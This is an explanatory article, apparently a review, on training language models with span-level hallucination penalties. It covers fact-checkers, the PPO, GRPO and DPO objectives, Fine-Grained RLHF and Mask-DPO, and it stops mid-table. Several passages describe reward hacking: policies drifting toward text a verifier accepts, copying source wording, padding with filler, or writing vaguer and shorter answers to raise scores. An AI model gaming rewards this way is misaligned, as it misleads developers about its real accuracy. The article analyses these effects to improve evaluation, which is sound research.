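# Span-level hallucination penalties as training rewards, and whether they make language models more accurate

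## How a factuality check becomes a training signal

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of its statements are hallucinations, meaning that they are false or that the model's evidence does not support them. The term covers failures of both factual accuracy and faithfulness. Factual accuracy is agreement with the world, so a model that writes a biography from memory has to get the dates right. Faithfulness is agreement with a document in the prompt, so a model that summarises a report should add nothing to it. A summary can be faithful to a mistaken report and repeat its factual errors.

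Developers try to reduce hallucinations through reinforcement learning, which comes after the initial training in which a model learns to predict text. The model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of text that scored well. This is simplest when an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in arithmetic. But a biography may contain forty statements, three of them wrong, and a single score for the whole answer doesn't identify which three. Several research groups have therefore trained models with span-level penalties, where a span is a run of consecutive tokens, such as a name, a date or a sentence. A fact-checker or detector marks the false spans, and training lowers the probability of those spans specifically.

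Published scores often improve after such training, but it is harder to tell why, because a model can also lower the number of marked statements by writing less, writing vaguely or declining to answer.

### From an answer to a list of verdicts

Most fact-checkers of long answers follow the same steps. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes one called BAFE. A language model first splits the answer into single checkable claims. BAFE then fetches a Wikipedia page for each claim, and a language model decides whether the page supports it. If not, BAFE rewrites the claim so that it makes sense alone (replacing "the film" with the film's title, say), runs one Google search and has the model check the claim against the results. A claim that fails both checks counts as an error. On 786 claims from biographies, BAFE's verdicts matched the majority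 view of three human annotators 89.31% of the time.

In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a biography of the Indian jurist Nisar Ahmad Kakru. Most of it is correct, but the checker rejects a sentence saying he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. A trainer can combine the verdicts on the biography's claims into a single score, such as the share of claims that the evidence supports, which makes a whole-answer reward. Or the trainer can attach each verdict to the words it concerns, which makes a dense reward.

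The checker gives verdicts on a list of claims that paraphrase the answer, and their wording seldom matches the original exactly. The trainer therefore needs an extra alignment step to find the tokens that each verdict applies to.

The verdicts come from three sources. Human annotators can read an answer and mark the faulty passages, as in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). A verifier, usually a language model with a search engine or a reference document, can do this automatically, as in BAFE. A trained classifier can also mark the tokens without looking anything up. It is called a detector if it reads the text and a probe if it reads the policy's internal activations.

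Cost explains much of the interest in trained classifiers. BAFE takes about seven minutes and 6.7 cents to check one answer. Zhao and colleagues put the cost of the older checker SAFE, which runs several searches for each claim, at nearly half a dollar per answer. Reinforcement learning needs many scored answers. One influential training run on mathematics sampled 64 answers to each question. At BAFE's price, checking 64 biographies of one person would cost about $4.30, and training runs use thousands of prompts.

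*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, May 2026) presents TokenHD, a recipe for training small models to give every token of a text a hallucination score between 0 and 1. These hallucinations are mostly errors in mathematical reasoning, such as wrong intermediate results, rather than factual errors such as a wrong birthday. Four larger "critic" models read solutions written by GPT-4o-mini and quoted the passages they judged to be wrong. Only 64% of these quotations matched the solution word for word, so a language model was used to restore the original wording, which raised the figure to 98%. Min and colleagues then combined the critics' marks, giving more weight to critics that agreed better with stronger models, and trained detectors of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on about 49,000 solutions.

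They measured success with an F1 score over tokens, which is high only if a detector finds most of the bad tokens and marks few good ones. They treated the combined marks of GPT-5 and o3 as correct. On the benchmark Math-500, the 8-billion-parameter detector scored 64.6, compared with 55.1 for QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, and 71.4 for o4-mini. In solutions without errors, the 8-billion-parameter detector wrongly marked a little over 1% of the tokens, and the smallest detector wrongly marked about 5%.

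Min and colleagues write that their approach "could potentially provide dense, token-level rewards", but they did not test this. They used the detector to choose the best of ten candidate solutions and to give a model hints for correcting its own work, neither of which changes the model that wrote the text. The detector's score on Math-500 fell from 64.6 to 41.4 when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the solutions instead of GPT-4o-mini. This matters for training because reinforcement learning changes how a model writes, so a detector used as a reward has to judge text increasingly unlike the text it was trained on. Min and colleagues recovered most of a similar loss on computer code by adding code to the detector's training data, which suggests that a trainer would have to keep retraining the detector alongside the language model.

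### From a verdict to a change in the model

The policy is the language model under training. At each position t it has a state sₜ, which is the prompt plus the text so far, and it gives the next token aₜ a probability π(aₜ | sₜ). Policy-gradient methods move the model's parameters in the direction

ĝ = E[ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Aₜ ]

where E is an average over sampled tokens. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes the token more probable. Aₜ is the advantage, a signed number: if it is positive the step raises the token's probability, if negative the step lowers it, and its size sets how far. Whatever a fact-checker has found out reaches the model only through Aₜ. The difference between a whole-answer reward and a dense one is therefore a difference in which tokens receive which advantage.

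Taking many steps on the same batch of samples with this formula tends to wreck the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with the problem by limiting how much credit a single update can earn. Their method, PPO, compares the policy's current probability for a token with the probability at the time of sampling, ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ), and maximises

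E[ min( ρₜ · Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ ) ]

With ε = 0.2, the objective stops increasing for a token with a positive advantage once the token's probability has risen by a fifth. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, and language model developers later adopted it.

PPO computes the advantage with the help of a second network, the value model V, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state:

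δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ) · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at position t, and γ and λ are constants of at most 1 that make distant rewards count for less. The quantity δₜ measures how much better or worse the outcome at position t was than V predicted.

In a robot simulation rewards arrive all the time. In language-model training, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out, usually only the last token gets a score, which makes it hard to train a value model that is right at every token, and the value model is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath*, a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced an alternative that needs no value model: Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, the reward model scores each one, and the advantage compares each answer with its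 group:

Aᵢ,ₜ = ( rᵢ − mean(r) ) / std(r)

The index t appears on the left and nowhere on the right. Every token of answer i gets the same advantage.

Suppose the policy writes four biographies of one person, each with ten claims, and the reward is the share of claims that the verifier accepts. Three biographies are entirely correct and score 1.0. The fourth has one wrong date and scores 0.9. Subtracting the mean (0.975) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.043) gives every token in the three correct biographies an advantage of +0.58 and every token in the fourth −1.73. The fourth biography's nine correct claims therefore receive the same penalty as the wrong date. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies the differences between answers when a group's scores are close, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among GRPO's biases. If all ten claims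 in the fourth biography had been false, its tokens would still have received −1.73.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, has the same coarseness without any reinforcement learning in the loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a fixed collection of answer pairs in which people have preferred one answer, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. They minimise

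−E[ log σ( β · log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ) ]

where x is the prompt, π₀ is a frozen reference model, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly training holds the policy near π₀. The gradient increases the likelihood of the preferred answer and decreases that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The log-probability of an answer is the sum over its tokens, so the push falls on all of them. To train for factual accuracy, a verifier can supply the preference in place of people. If it accepts 14 of 20 claims in one biography and 12 of 20 in another, DPO makes the six rejected claims in the winner more likely and the twelve accepted claims in the loser less likely. Where both biographies contain the same sentence the two pushes roughly cancel, but long answers seldom overlap that neatly.

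A whole-answer reward can still work. The correct sentence about schooling that shared a biography with the wrong date will turn up in other samples without it, and there its tokens will get a positive advantage. Over many groups, the accidental penalties tend to cancel out, while those on the wrong date accumulate. But the signal is noisy, and the noise grows with the number of statements that share a score. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* makes roughly this argument, describing the whole-answer reward as a sparse signal that makes training unreliable for long text. It adds that people find it hard to say which of two answers is better when each has a different mixture of faults. The argument for dense rewards is therefore about efficiency, since they teach the model the same thing from fewer samples. It is a good argument, but it leaves open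 what the model is being taught.

### Penalties that travel and penalties that stay put

A trainer who has a separate reward for each sentence or claim must still choose which tokens each reward applies to. Some methods pass a penalty back to earlier tokens. For example, *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant of GRPO for step-by-step reasoning that normalises the rewards of all steps, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps.

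Suppose an answer has four sentences, only the third is false, and the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1. If, for simplicity, this answer is the whole group, the normalised rewards are +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 and +0.58. Adding each sentence's normalised reward to those of the sentences after it gives 0, −0.58, −1.15 and +0.58. The false sentence rightly gets the largest penalty, but the second sentence, which is correct, gets half that penalty only because it comes before the false one.

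PPO passes penalties back to earlier tokens at reduced strength. In its formula for Aₜ, a surprise k tokens later has weight (γλ)ᵏ. If γλ is 0.95, for example, a penalty has about 60% of its strength ten tokens earlier and 8% fifty tokens earlier. If the value model has learned to predict the penalty, most of the change in V occurs at the token where the error became likely, which may be well before the error itself.

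One reason to apply part of a penalty to earlier tokens is that an early error might cause later ones. Zhao and colleagues tested that idea on biographies. They made the first sentence false, let GPT-4o continue, and compared the result with continuations of the original sentence. Precision in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and precision across all the later sentences was slightly higher after the false opening. An unsupported claim made the next one a little more likely to be unsupported, but the effect was gone two claims later. This reason therefore looks weak for biographies, though mathematical proofs may well differ.

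The other, stronger reason to pass the penalty back is that by the time the model has written "In 2009, he was", it has already committed to a date. Passing the penalty back reaches the earlier point where the model could have written something else. However, the model probably learns from this to avoid starting such a sentence at all.

Other methods set each token's advantage directly from the verdict on it. *BALTO* (2026), for example, takes the advantage from a label, which is −1 if the token is directly responsible for a false claim, +1 if it belongs to a supported claim, and 0 if it lies outside any checkable claim or is a correct word inside a false one. If overlapping claims give a token different labels, −1 takes precedence. In the sentence about Kakru's promotion, such a scheme would ideally put −1 on "2009" without penalizing his name or office.

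Even a precise penalty only lowers the probability of the wrong date and doesn't supply the right one. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so whatever "2009" loses goes to the other candidates, roughly in proportion to the probability they already had. If the model gave 50% to 2009 and 40% to 2010, a penalty on 2009 makes 2010 the most likely year, and training has brought out something the model partly knew. If the remaining probability is spread thinly over twenty other years, the model usually gives a different wrong year. After enough penalties on those as well, the best continuation left may be "later" or a full stop.

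### Counting what the training changed

The standard measure for long answers goes back to *FActScore* (2023), which calculates precision by dividing the number of supported claims in an answer by the total number of claims, then averaging over the prompts that the model answers. *FActScore* warns that a model may score higher by abstaining often or stating fewer facts, even though nobody wants that. Because the average excludes declined prompts, a model could raise its score by answering only prompts about famous people.

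*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes the measures meant to close this gap. Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the evidence supports. Precision is P = S/T, and S itself is the supported-claim count, or detail level. True recall would need a list of everything worth saying about the subject, which nobody has, so the usual substitute is R = min(1, S/K), where K is a fixed number. F1@K is the harmonic mean of P and R, 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either is low. For biographies, the paper uses K = 20, the median number of claims in an earlier pool of answers.

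Suppose a biography makes 20 claims and the evidence supports 12 of them. The table lists its scores with K = 20, then its scores after each of several changes.

| Change to the answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Drop 5 false claims | 15 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Keep only 5 true claims | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
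| Add 10 true claims that do not address the prompt | 30 | 22 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Replace 5 false claims with correct ones | 20 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Replace 5 false claims with vague true ones | 20 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| None, but the verifier wrongly accepts 5 false claims | 20 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Every change in the table raises precision, and all but the drastic cut to five claims also raise F1@20. Four different answers score 0.85. One corrects five facts that the original got wrong, while another is the original text, errors included. So a better score after training may come from any of these five changes.

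- Corrected claims. The model now writes true, specific statements where it used to write false ones. The supported-claim count should rise while the length stays about the same, and the new claims should be as detailed as the old.
- Omitted doubtful claims. The false statements have gone and nothing has taken their place. The total number of claims falls and the supported-claim count stays level, or falls too if training has cut some true statements along with the false. A refusal is the extreme case.
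- Vaguer claims. "Born on 25 October 1949" becomes "born in the late 1940s". No count of claims can show this, and someone has to read the answers or measure how specific they are.
- Filler. The model pads the answer with true claims that do not address the prompt. Precision and the supported-claim count rise together, which looks just like knowledge unless the evaluation filters claims for relevance, and such filters throw out some relevant claims as well.
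- Errors of the verifier. The model has drifted towards statements that the verifier accepts, whether or not they are true. A false claim may slip through because a search result seems to support it, and a true one may fail because the search found nothing; when Amatya and colleagues audited their verifier, the mistakes were mostly rejections of true claims.

A model becomes more accurate in the sense most readers have in mind only when it replaces false claims with correct ones. Omitting false claims can still help, since a reader may prefer twelve true statements to twelve true ones mixed with eight false ones, but it gives the user a less detailed answer.

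The five changes can also occur together. A model penalized for false dates could correct some, delete others and make the rest vaguer in a single training run, and the average score would not show the proportions. A paper that reports only precision leaves nearly all the possible mixtures open, and adding the number of supported claims and the total number of claims would rule out many of them.

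### Shorter answers score better anyway

Leaving out claims can raise a model's precision without any training. Zhao and colleagues showed this by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people of varied profession and fame, changing only the requested length, from around 100 to 500 words in steps of 100. BAFE then checked every claim and found support for about 94.5% of them at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% near 500. On a second set of 140 subjects that were not people, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9% over the same range.

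The model was the same in all these conditions. A training method that only shortened biographies from 500 words to 100 would therefore raise measured factual accuracy by about four points without teaching the model any new facts.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the cause. Their test with altered first sentences had ruled out the spread of early errors, and they also tested whether a long preceding text lowers precision in itself. GPT-4o wrote 100 to 500 words on a person's early life or personal life, then 200 words on the career. Precision in the career section stayed between 92.3% and 92.8% however long the first section was. Precision did depend on how much the model had to write about a single topic. They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two, keeping the total number of words on each topic equal. Splitting the words over two topics gave higher precision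 for every pair of topics, by 2.3 to 2.9 points; for early life and personal life, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model states its most reliable facts first and must add less certain ones as the text gets longer. The Kakru biography fits this explanation, since the sentence about the 2009 promotion appears in the 200-word version but not in the 100-word one. The evidence comes from GPT-4o's outputs, because nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the knowledge stored in the model. Zhao and colleagues also caution that other models may behave differently, especially those that follow length instructions less closely. If the explanation does hold for other models, a policy trained under a hallucination penalty could easily reduce that penalty by writing less, because stopping earlier removes the most doubtful claims first.

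F1@K's recall term penalizes omissions only when an answer has fewer than K supported claims. In Zhao and colleagues' test with altered first sentences, the ordinary biographies contained an average of about 60 claims after the opening sentence. At 90% precision, about 54 of those would be supported. With K = 20, the recall term would already be at its cap, and the model could drop thirty true claims without lowering F1@20, provided that precision held. When answers contain many more than K claims, the number of supported claims has to be reported alongside F1@K for omissions to be visible. Different checkers split text into claims differently, so a K chosen for one does not transfer to another.

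## Sentence-level rewards learned from human annotators: Fine-Grained RLHF

Rewarding a language model separately for each sentence's accuracy goes back to June 2023, when Zeqiu Wu, Yushi Hu and colleagues published *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In standard RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains on the reward model's single score for each answer. Wu and colleagues instead had people mark the faults within an answer.

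The policy was T5-large, an older Google model with fewer than a billion parameters, and its scores are now outdated. Other researchers still reuse the design and the data, and the experiments in which Wu and colleagues weakened or removed one of the rewards are direct evidence of how a policy responds to a penalty on false sentences.

### What the annotators marked

The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages in the prompt. A typical question is "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?", which is ambiguous because Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden that July. A good answer names both. Wu and colleagues call their measure factuality, but all the question-answering results below concern faithfulness to the passages in the prompt. The dataset, QA-Feedback, has 3,853 training, 500 development and 948 test questions, and the human reference answers average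 about 65 words.

Wu and colleagues first trained T5-large on human-written answers to 1,000 of the questions. This starting policy then answered the remaining training and development questions, and 15 crowd workers annotated one answer to each. They highlighted every stretch of text that was irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, inconsistent with the passages or impossible to verify from them. They also listed the passage sentences that the answer should have used and wrote a corrected version.

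Annotators gave a span with several faults only one label, and irrelevance took priority. If a statement was both off-topic and false, they marked it irrelevant and didn't check the fact. Irrelevance, repetition and incoherence made up 76% of the marked spans, and factual errors made up 24%. Three quarters of the answers left out information that the passages contained.

Two annotators marked the same 300 answers and rarely agreed on exactly where a faulty span began and ended. They agreed much more often on larger units, matching on relevance for 83% of sub-sentences (the pieces between commas or semicolons) and on factual errors for 92% of sentences. Wu and colleagues therefore rewarded relevance per sub-sentence, factuality per sentence and completeness per answer.

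| Reward model | Fault it detects | Unit | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence | 15,438 sub-sentences | 69.6% |
| Factuality | Facts that the passages contradict or do not contain | Sentence | 5,011 sentences | 77.8% |
| Completeness | Missing information | Whole answer | 6,821 pairs of answers | 70.9% of pairs |

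All three reward models are copies of Longformer-base, a network that processes long texts but doesn't generate text. The factuality model takes the question, the passages and the answer as input, with a separator token before each sentence of the answer. At each separator it predicts whether the next sentence contains an error, and the sentence gets a reward of −1 if it predicts an error and +1 if it doesn't. The relevance model works the same way on sub-sentences, without the passages. Wu and colleagues trained the completeness model on pairs of answers to score the one with less missing information higher. They built these pairs automatically, by checking how well each answer covered the passage sentences that the workers' corrected version drew on.

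The factuality model was 77.8% accurate, but about 68% of its training sentences had no errors, so marking every sentence correct would be about 68% accurate on a similar mix. Wu and colleagues read 20 of the model's mistakes and found that it often misjudged sentences that heavily rephrased the passages instead of copying them.

### The reward at the end of each segment

Suppose reward model k divides the answer y to prompt x into segments, and segment j ends at token Tⱼᵏ. The reward at token t is

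rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1[t = Tⱼᵏ] · wₖ · Rₖ(x, y, j) − β · log( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ) )

The indicator 1[t = Tⱼᵏ] equals 1 at the last token of a segment and 0 elsewhere, so the policy receives each reward Rₖ at the end of its segment. The weights wₖ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The last term penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting policy π₀. PPO then computes advantages from these rewards.

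Wu and colleagues illustrate the scheme with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The sampled answer begins with the false claim "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes", then correctly explains in its second sentence that water boils at a lower temperature there. Leaving out the drift term, the last token of the first sentence receives +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, a total of −0.2. The last token of the second sentence receives +0.3 for relevance, +0.5 for factuality and +0.3 for completeness, a total of +1.1. Although the answer gets the question wrong, its rewards total +0.9, whereas the whole-answer reward in the same illustration is −0.35.

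The advantage of the false word, "longer", depends on the rewards for both sentences. Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.95. If γ is 1, each word is one token, and the untrained value model predicts zero everywhere, the word's own sentence contributes −0.14 to its advantage and the next sentence contributes +0.39. The total is positive, so the first updates would make the error more likely. The advantage becomes negative only once the value model has learned to predict the later reward.

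The weights also determine when adding a sentence raises the reward. A relevant sentence with no commas adds 0.8 if it is true and subtracts 0.2 if it is false, so adding one raises the expected reward whenever it has more than a 20% chance of passing the factuality check. A true but irrelevant sentence still adds 0.2. If the scheme penalized false sentences and gave nothing for true ones, no answer could score higher than an empty one. These weights instead encourage longer answers, as long as the added text is likely to pass the factuality check, and the safest text to add is copied from the passages in the prompt.

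### Results against whole-answer rewards

Wu and colleagues compared their method with three baselines: the starting policy, the same policy trained with a whole-answer reward learned from the workers' preferences, and T5-large fine-tuned on human-written answers to all the training questions. Writing an answer takes about 15 minutes, while marking the errors in an answer or comparing four answers took about 6 minutes.

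The same workers then marked errors in each system's answers to 200 test questions. The fine-grained policy had the lowest share of sub-sentences with factual errors. The preference-trained policy also made far fewer factual errors than the starting policy, but it wrote more irrelevant or repetitive text. The workers mostly saw no difference in completeness, but they favoured the fine-grained answer over the preference-trained one in 19.5% of cases and the reverse in 9.5%. The split on overall quality was closer, with the fine-grained answer preferred on 61 questions (30.5%) and the preference-trained answer on 49 (24.5%). Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly 30% of the time.

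On the full test set, the factuality reward model found no error in 74.9% of the starting policy's sentences, 75.6% after full supervised training, 78.1% after preference training and 81.6% after fine-grained training. The human evaluation is better evidence, because the same model supplied the training reward and reward hacking would also raise these scores. Even so, preference training, which rewards whole answers, achieved nearly half of the gain from fine-grained training, although its reward model predicted the workers' preferences in only 57.2% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The two methods differ in the quality of their reward models and the faults they target as well as in reward density, and the comparison cannot separate these effects.

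A smaller experiment on toxic language better isolates the effect of reward density. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model from 2019, using an automatic toxicity score from 0 to 1. One version received 1 minus the score of the complete text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to how much that sentence lowered the score, or a penalty if it raised the score. These sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward minus a constant, so the two versions differ mainly in when the model receives the reward. Average worst-case toxicity over four samples was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards, which also reduced toxicity in fewer training steps. However, Wu and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each version, and the texts were at most 48 tokens long. They did not publish a similar comparison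 of learning speed for question answering, so the claim that dense rewards need fewer samples to reduce hallucinations relies on an analogy with toxicity.

### Changing and removing the rewards

In one further experiment, Wu and colleagues removed one reward model at a time. In another, they varied the relevance weight and kept the other two weights fixed. Their own reward models produced all the scores below except length. The first five rows come from the development questions and the last three from the test questions.

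| Training reward | Average length | Sentences passed as factual | Sub-sentences passed as relevant | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 96.7 | 73.5% | 51.4% | 0.07 |
| All three | 101.8 | 82.5% | 51.6% | 0.27 |
| No relevance reward | 179.3 | 77.1% | 24.9% | 0.74 |
| No factuality reward | 78.1 | 64.0% | 71.6% | −0.18 |
| No completeness reward | 93.9 | 79.9% | 56.5% | 0.12 |
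| Relevance weight 0.4 | 74.9 | 76.0% | 63.7% | −0.23 |
| Relevance weight 0.3 | 98.7 | 81.6% | 51.3% | 0.14 |
| Relevance weight 0.2 | 109.6 | 86.0% | 42.5% | 0.24 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages and its answers became 75% longer. Without the factuality reward, it answered briefly and directly but was less faithful than before training. One test question was how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground off Tuscany in 2012. According to the passages, the whole disaster cost about $2 billion, including compensation and scrapping. The policy trained without the factuality reward gave this as the cost of raising the ship. The policy trained with all three rewards described the accident and correctly gave $2 billion as the cost of the whole disaster. Its answer was faithful but didn't answer the question.

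Removing the completeness reward had a milder effect. Answers became slightly shorter than the starting policy's and left out relevant information. In the *Costa Concordia* case, this policy also gave the ship a sister ship's handover date from the passages, an error that can result from copying a sentence and getting only the ship's name wrong.

These experiments are early evidence that a factuality reward needs something to balance it, although the risk here was that the model would pad its answers, not that it would say too little. Longer answers were more faithful, presumably because T5-large could always copy another sentence from the passages it was given. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite when GPT-4o wrote from memory.

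Adding safe sentences also lowers the error rate, even if the number of errors stays the same. If sentences have about the same length in every run, the answers at relevance weight 0.4 contain roughly 18 units of text that the factuality model rejects and 57 that it accepts. At weight 0.2, they contain about 15 rejected units and 94 accepted ones. So the error rate falls from 24% to 14% mostly because there is more accepted text.

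*ALaRM* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reused the dataset, starting policy and factuality model from Fine-Grained RLHF, and ran each training method three times. With the factuality reward alone, answers averaged 116.8 tokens, compared with 87.8 under a whole-answer reward from a much larger reward model. The share of sentences judged factual was only slightly higher (75.2% against 73.6%), and the larger model's rating of overall quality fell. Adding the factuality reward only for answers that already scored well overall gave the same 75.2% with an average of 97.6 tokens, about a sixth shorter than under the factuality reward alone.

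### Corrections, omissions and copied text

With all three rewards at their normal weights, the policy improved its score without writing less. Average length on the development questions rose from 96.7 to 101.8, and the same rough calculation gives about 30% less rejected text and 18% more accepted text. Workers also judged the fine-grained policy's answer more complete than the starting policy's twice as often as the reverse. The policy must therefore have replaced some false statements with supported ones. In the Canadian example, the starting policy had Meighen in office continuously from 1920 to 1926, while the fine-grained policy correctly gave his two separate terms. The preference-trained policy did too, so this correction didn't require sentence-level rewards.

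Such corrections are much easier here than in a biography written from memory, because the right date is already in the prompt. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether their method improves factual accuracy without a source, or what the policy does when the passages lack the answer.

Filler is harder to rule out. The relevance model's pass rate barely changed during training, but nearly half of the sub-sentences failed it both before and after. The human factual-error rate leaves out sub-sentences whose only fault is irrelevance, so the crudest padding doesn't dilute it. But a false statement is also left out if it is irrelevant enough.

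Nobody counted supported claims or measured how specific they were, so a shift towards vaguer statements could have gone unnoticed unless it removed something that workers then listed as missing. The copying is also hard to interpret. The factuality model often misjudged rephrased sentences, so a policy could get more reward by keeping the wording of the passages, which makes errors rarer but doesn't show that the policy understands the passages any better.

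The imperfect reward models prompted a follow-up, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which trained T5 policies of three sizes on the same dataset, using reward models stopped at different points in their training. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting. But they scored the policies with three other reward models instead of human readers, so the result may reflect those models' biases as much as the quality of the answers. The accuracies of the three scoring models match those of Wu and colleagues' models to the decimal.

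Recent papers on balancing competing goals, such as *Bone Soups* (2025) and *Merge and Guide* (2025), test their methods with the dataset and reward models. *FoRAG* (2024), which also concerns answers based on retrieved documents, refines the reward by evaluating claims within sentences and assigning rewards to single tokens. It treats the 2023 method as a special case. Later systems for token-level rewards, including *BALTO*, mostly use automatic verifiers instead of crowd workers.

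## Preference training on checked sentences: Mask-DPO and FactAlign

Fine-Grained RLHF needed three reward models, a value model and PPO to train one small policy. DPO needs only a fixed set of answer pairs, and researchers soon began to build these pairs with automatic fact-checkers instead of human judges. Mask-DPO and FactAlign later added sentence-level verdicts to this simpler kind of training. Mask-DPO leaves some sentences out of DPO's loss, and FactAlign gives each sentence its own label. In both, the policy answers from memory and the checker consults documents that the policy doesn't see, so the results below concern factual accuracy.

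### How a preferred answer teaches errors

Suppose a policy writes two four-sentence answers to "Who was Marie Curie?" A verifier accepts three sentences of answer A and two of answer B, so A becomes the preferred answer. The table shows the verdict on each sentence and which way plain DPO and Mask-DPO push its probability.

| Sentence | Verdict | Plain DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1. She was born in Warsaw in 1867. | True | Up | Up |
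| A2. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. | True | Up | Up |
| A3. She won her second Nobel Prize in 1921. | False (1911) | Up | None |
| A4. She died in France in 1934. | True | Up | Up |
| B1. She was born in Kraków. | False | Down | Down |
| B2. She and her husband Pierre discovered polonium and radium. | True | Down | None |
| B3. She was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. | True | Down | None |
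| B4. She died in 1944. | False | Down | Down |

Plain DPO treats each answer as a whole, so it raises the probability of all four sentences in A and lowers the probability of all four in B. Three of these eight changes are in the wrong direction. The policy becomes more likely to date the second prize to 1921 and less likely to mention polonium and radium. In reinforcement learning, such errors tend to cancel out over many samples, but a DPO dataset often has only one pair for each question, so they are less likely to cancel out.

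*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) measures the damage in a purer case, where many of the rejected answers have no factual errors. All three models tested scored lower after plain DPO than without preference training. The score fell by 0.359 for a Qwen3 model, for which only 13% of the rejected answers were factually wrong, and by 0.011 for a Gemma 4 model, for which 73% were wrong. This pattern fits the argument about mixed pairs, but three models are few, and they differ in other ways too.

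### Masking the misleading sentences

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the misleading sentences from the loss. Its annotator, ANAH-v2, is a language model that labels an answer one sentence at a time. It checks whether the sentence states any fact, extracts the relevant part of a reference document, and assigns one of four labels: no facts, no hallucination, contradictory or unverifiable. The first two labels count as correct and the last two as hallucinated.

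To build the pairs, Gu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions. They scored each answer by its share of correct sentences, then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They dropped a pair if the two answers were identical, if the better one had no correct sentence, or if the worse one had no false sentence.

For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to prompt x, let

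M⁺ = Σ log( π(sᵢ | x, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁) / π₀(sᵢ | x, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁) ), summed over the correct sentences sᵢ of y⁺

M⁻ = the same sum over the false sentences of y⁻

Mask-DPO then minimises

−E[ log σ( β · M⁺ − β · M⁻ ) ]

This is the DPO loss with some sentences left out. In the Curie pair, five sentences still contribute to the loss, and all five push the model in the right direction. But the mask only removes the encouragement that plain DPO gave to the 1921 date. The loss penalizes the date only if it also appears in an answer bad enough to become the rejected half of a pair.

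A masked sentence also stays in the text. The probability of A4 depends on everything before it, so the policy learns to write a true sentence about Curie's death after a false one about her prize. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), a paper on models that describe images, criticises Mask-DPO for this. In its experiments, the choice of context had a large effect on the trained model, even though the context was left out of the loss.

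### More accurate, with fewer facts

Gu and colleagues tested the trained policy on 177 questions from the same collection, on topics that did not occur in training, and on 183 requests for biographies. ANAH-v2 scored the answers to the first set, and the FActScore checker scored the answers to both. Their baselines included FactTune, an earlier method that applies plain DPO to whole answers ranked by FActScore. In the table, sentence counts are totals over the test set and claim counts are averages per biography.

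| Policy | Correct sentences | False sentences | Score (ANAH-v2) | Supported claims per biography | Unsupported claims per biography | Precision (FActScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 16.8 | 31.6 | 30.3% |
| FactTune | 657 | 499 | 56.8% | 15.9 | 24.0 | 38.0% |
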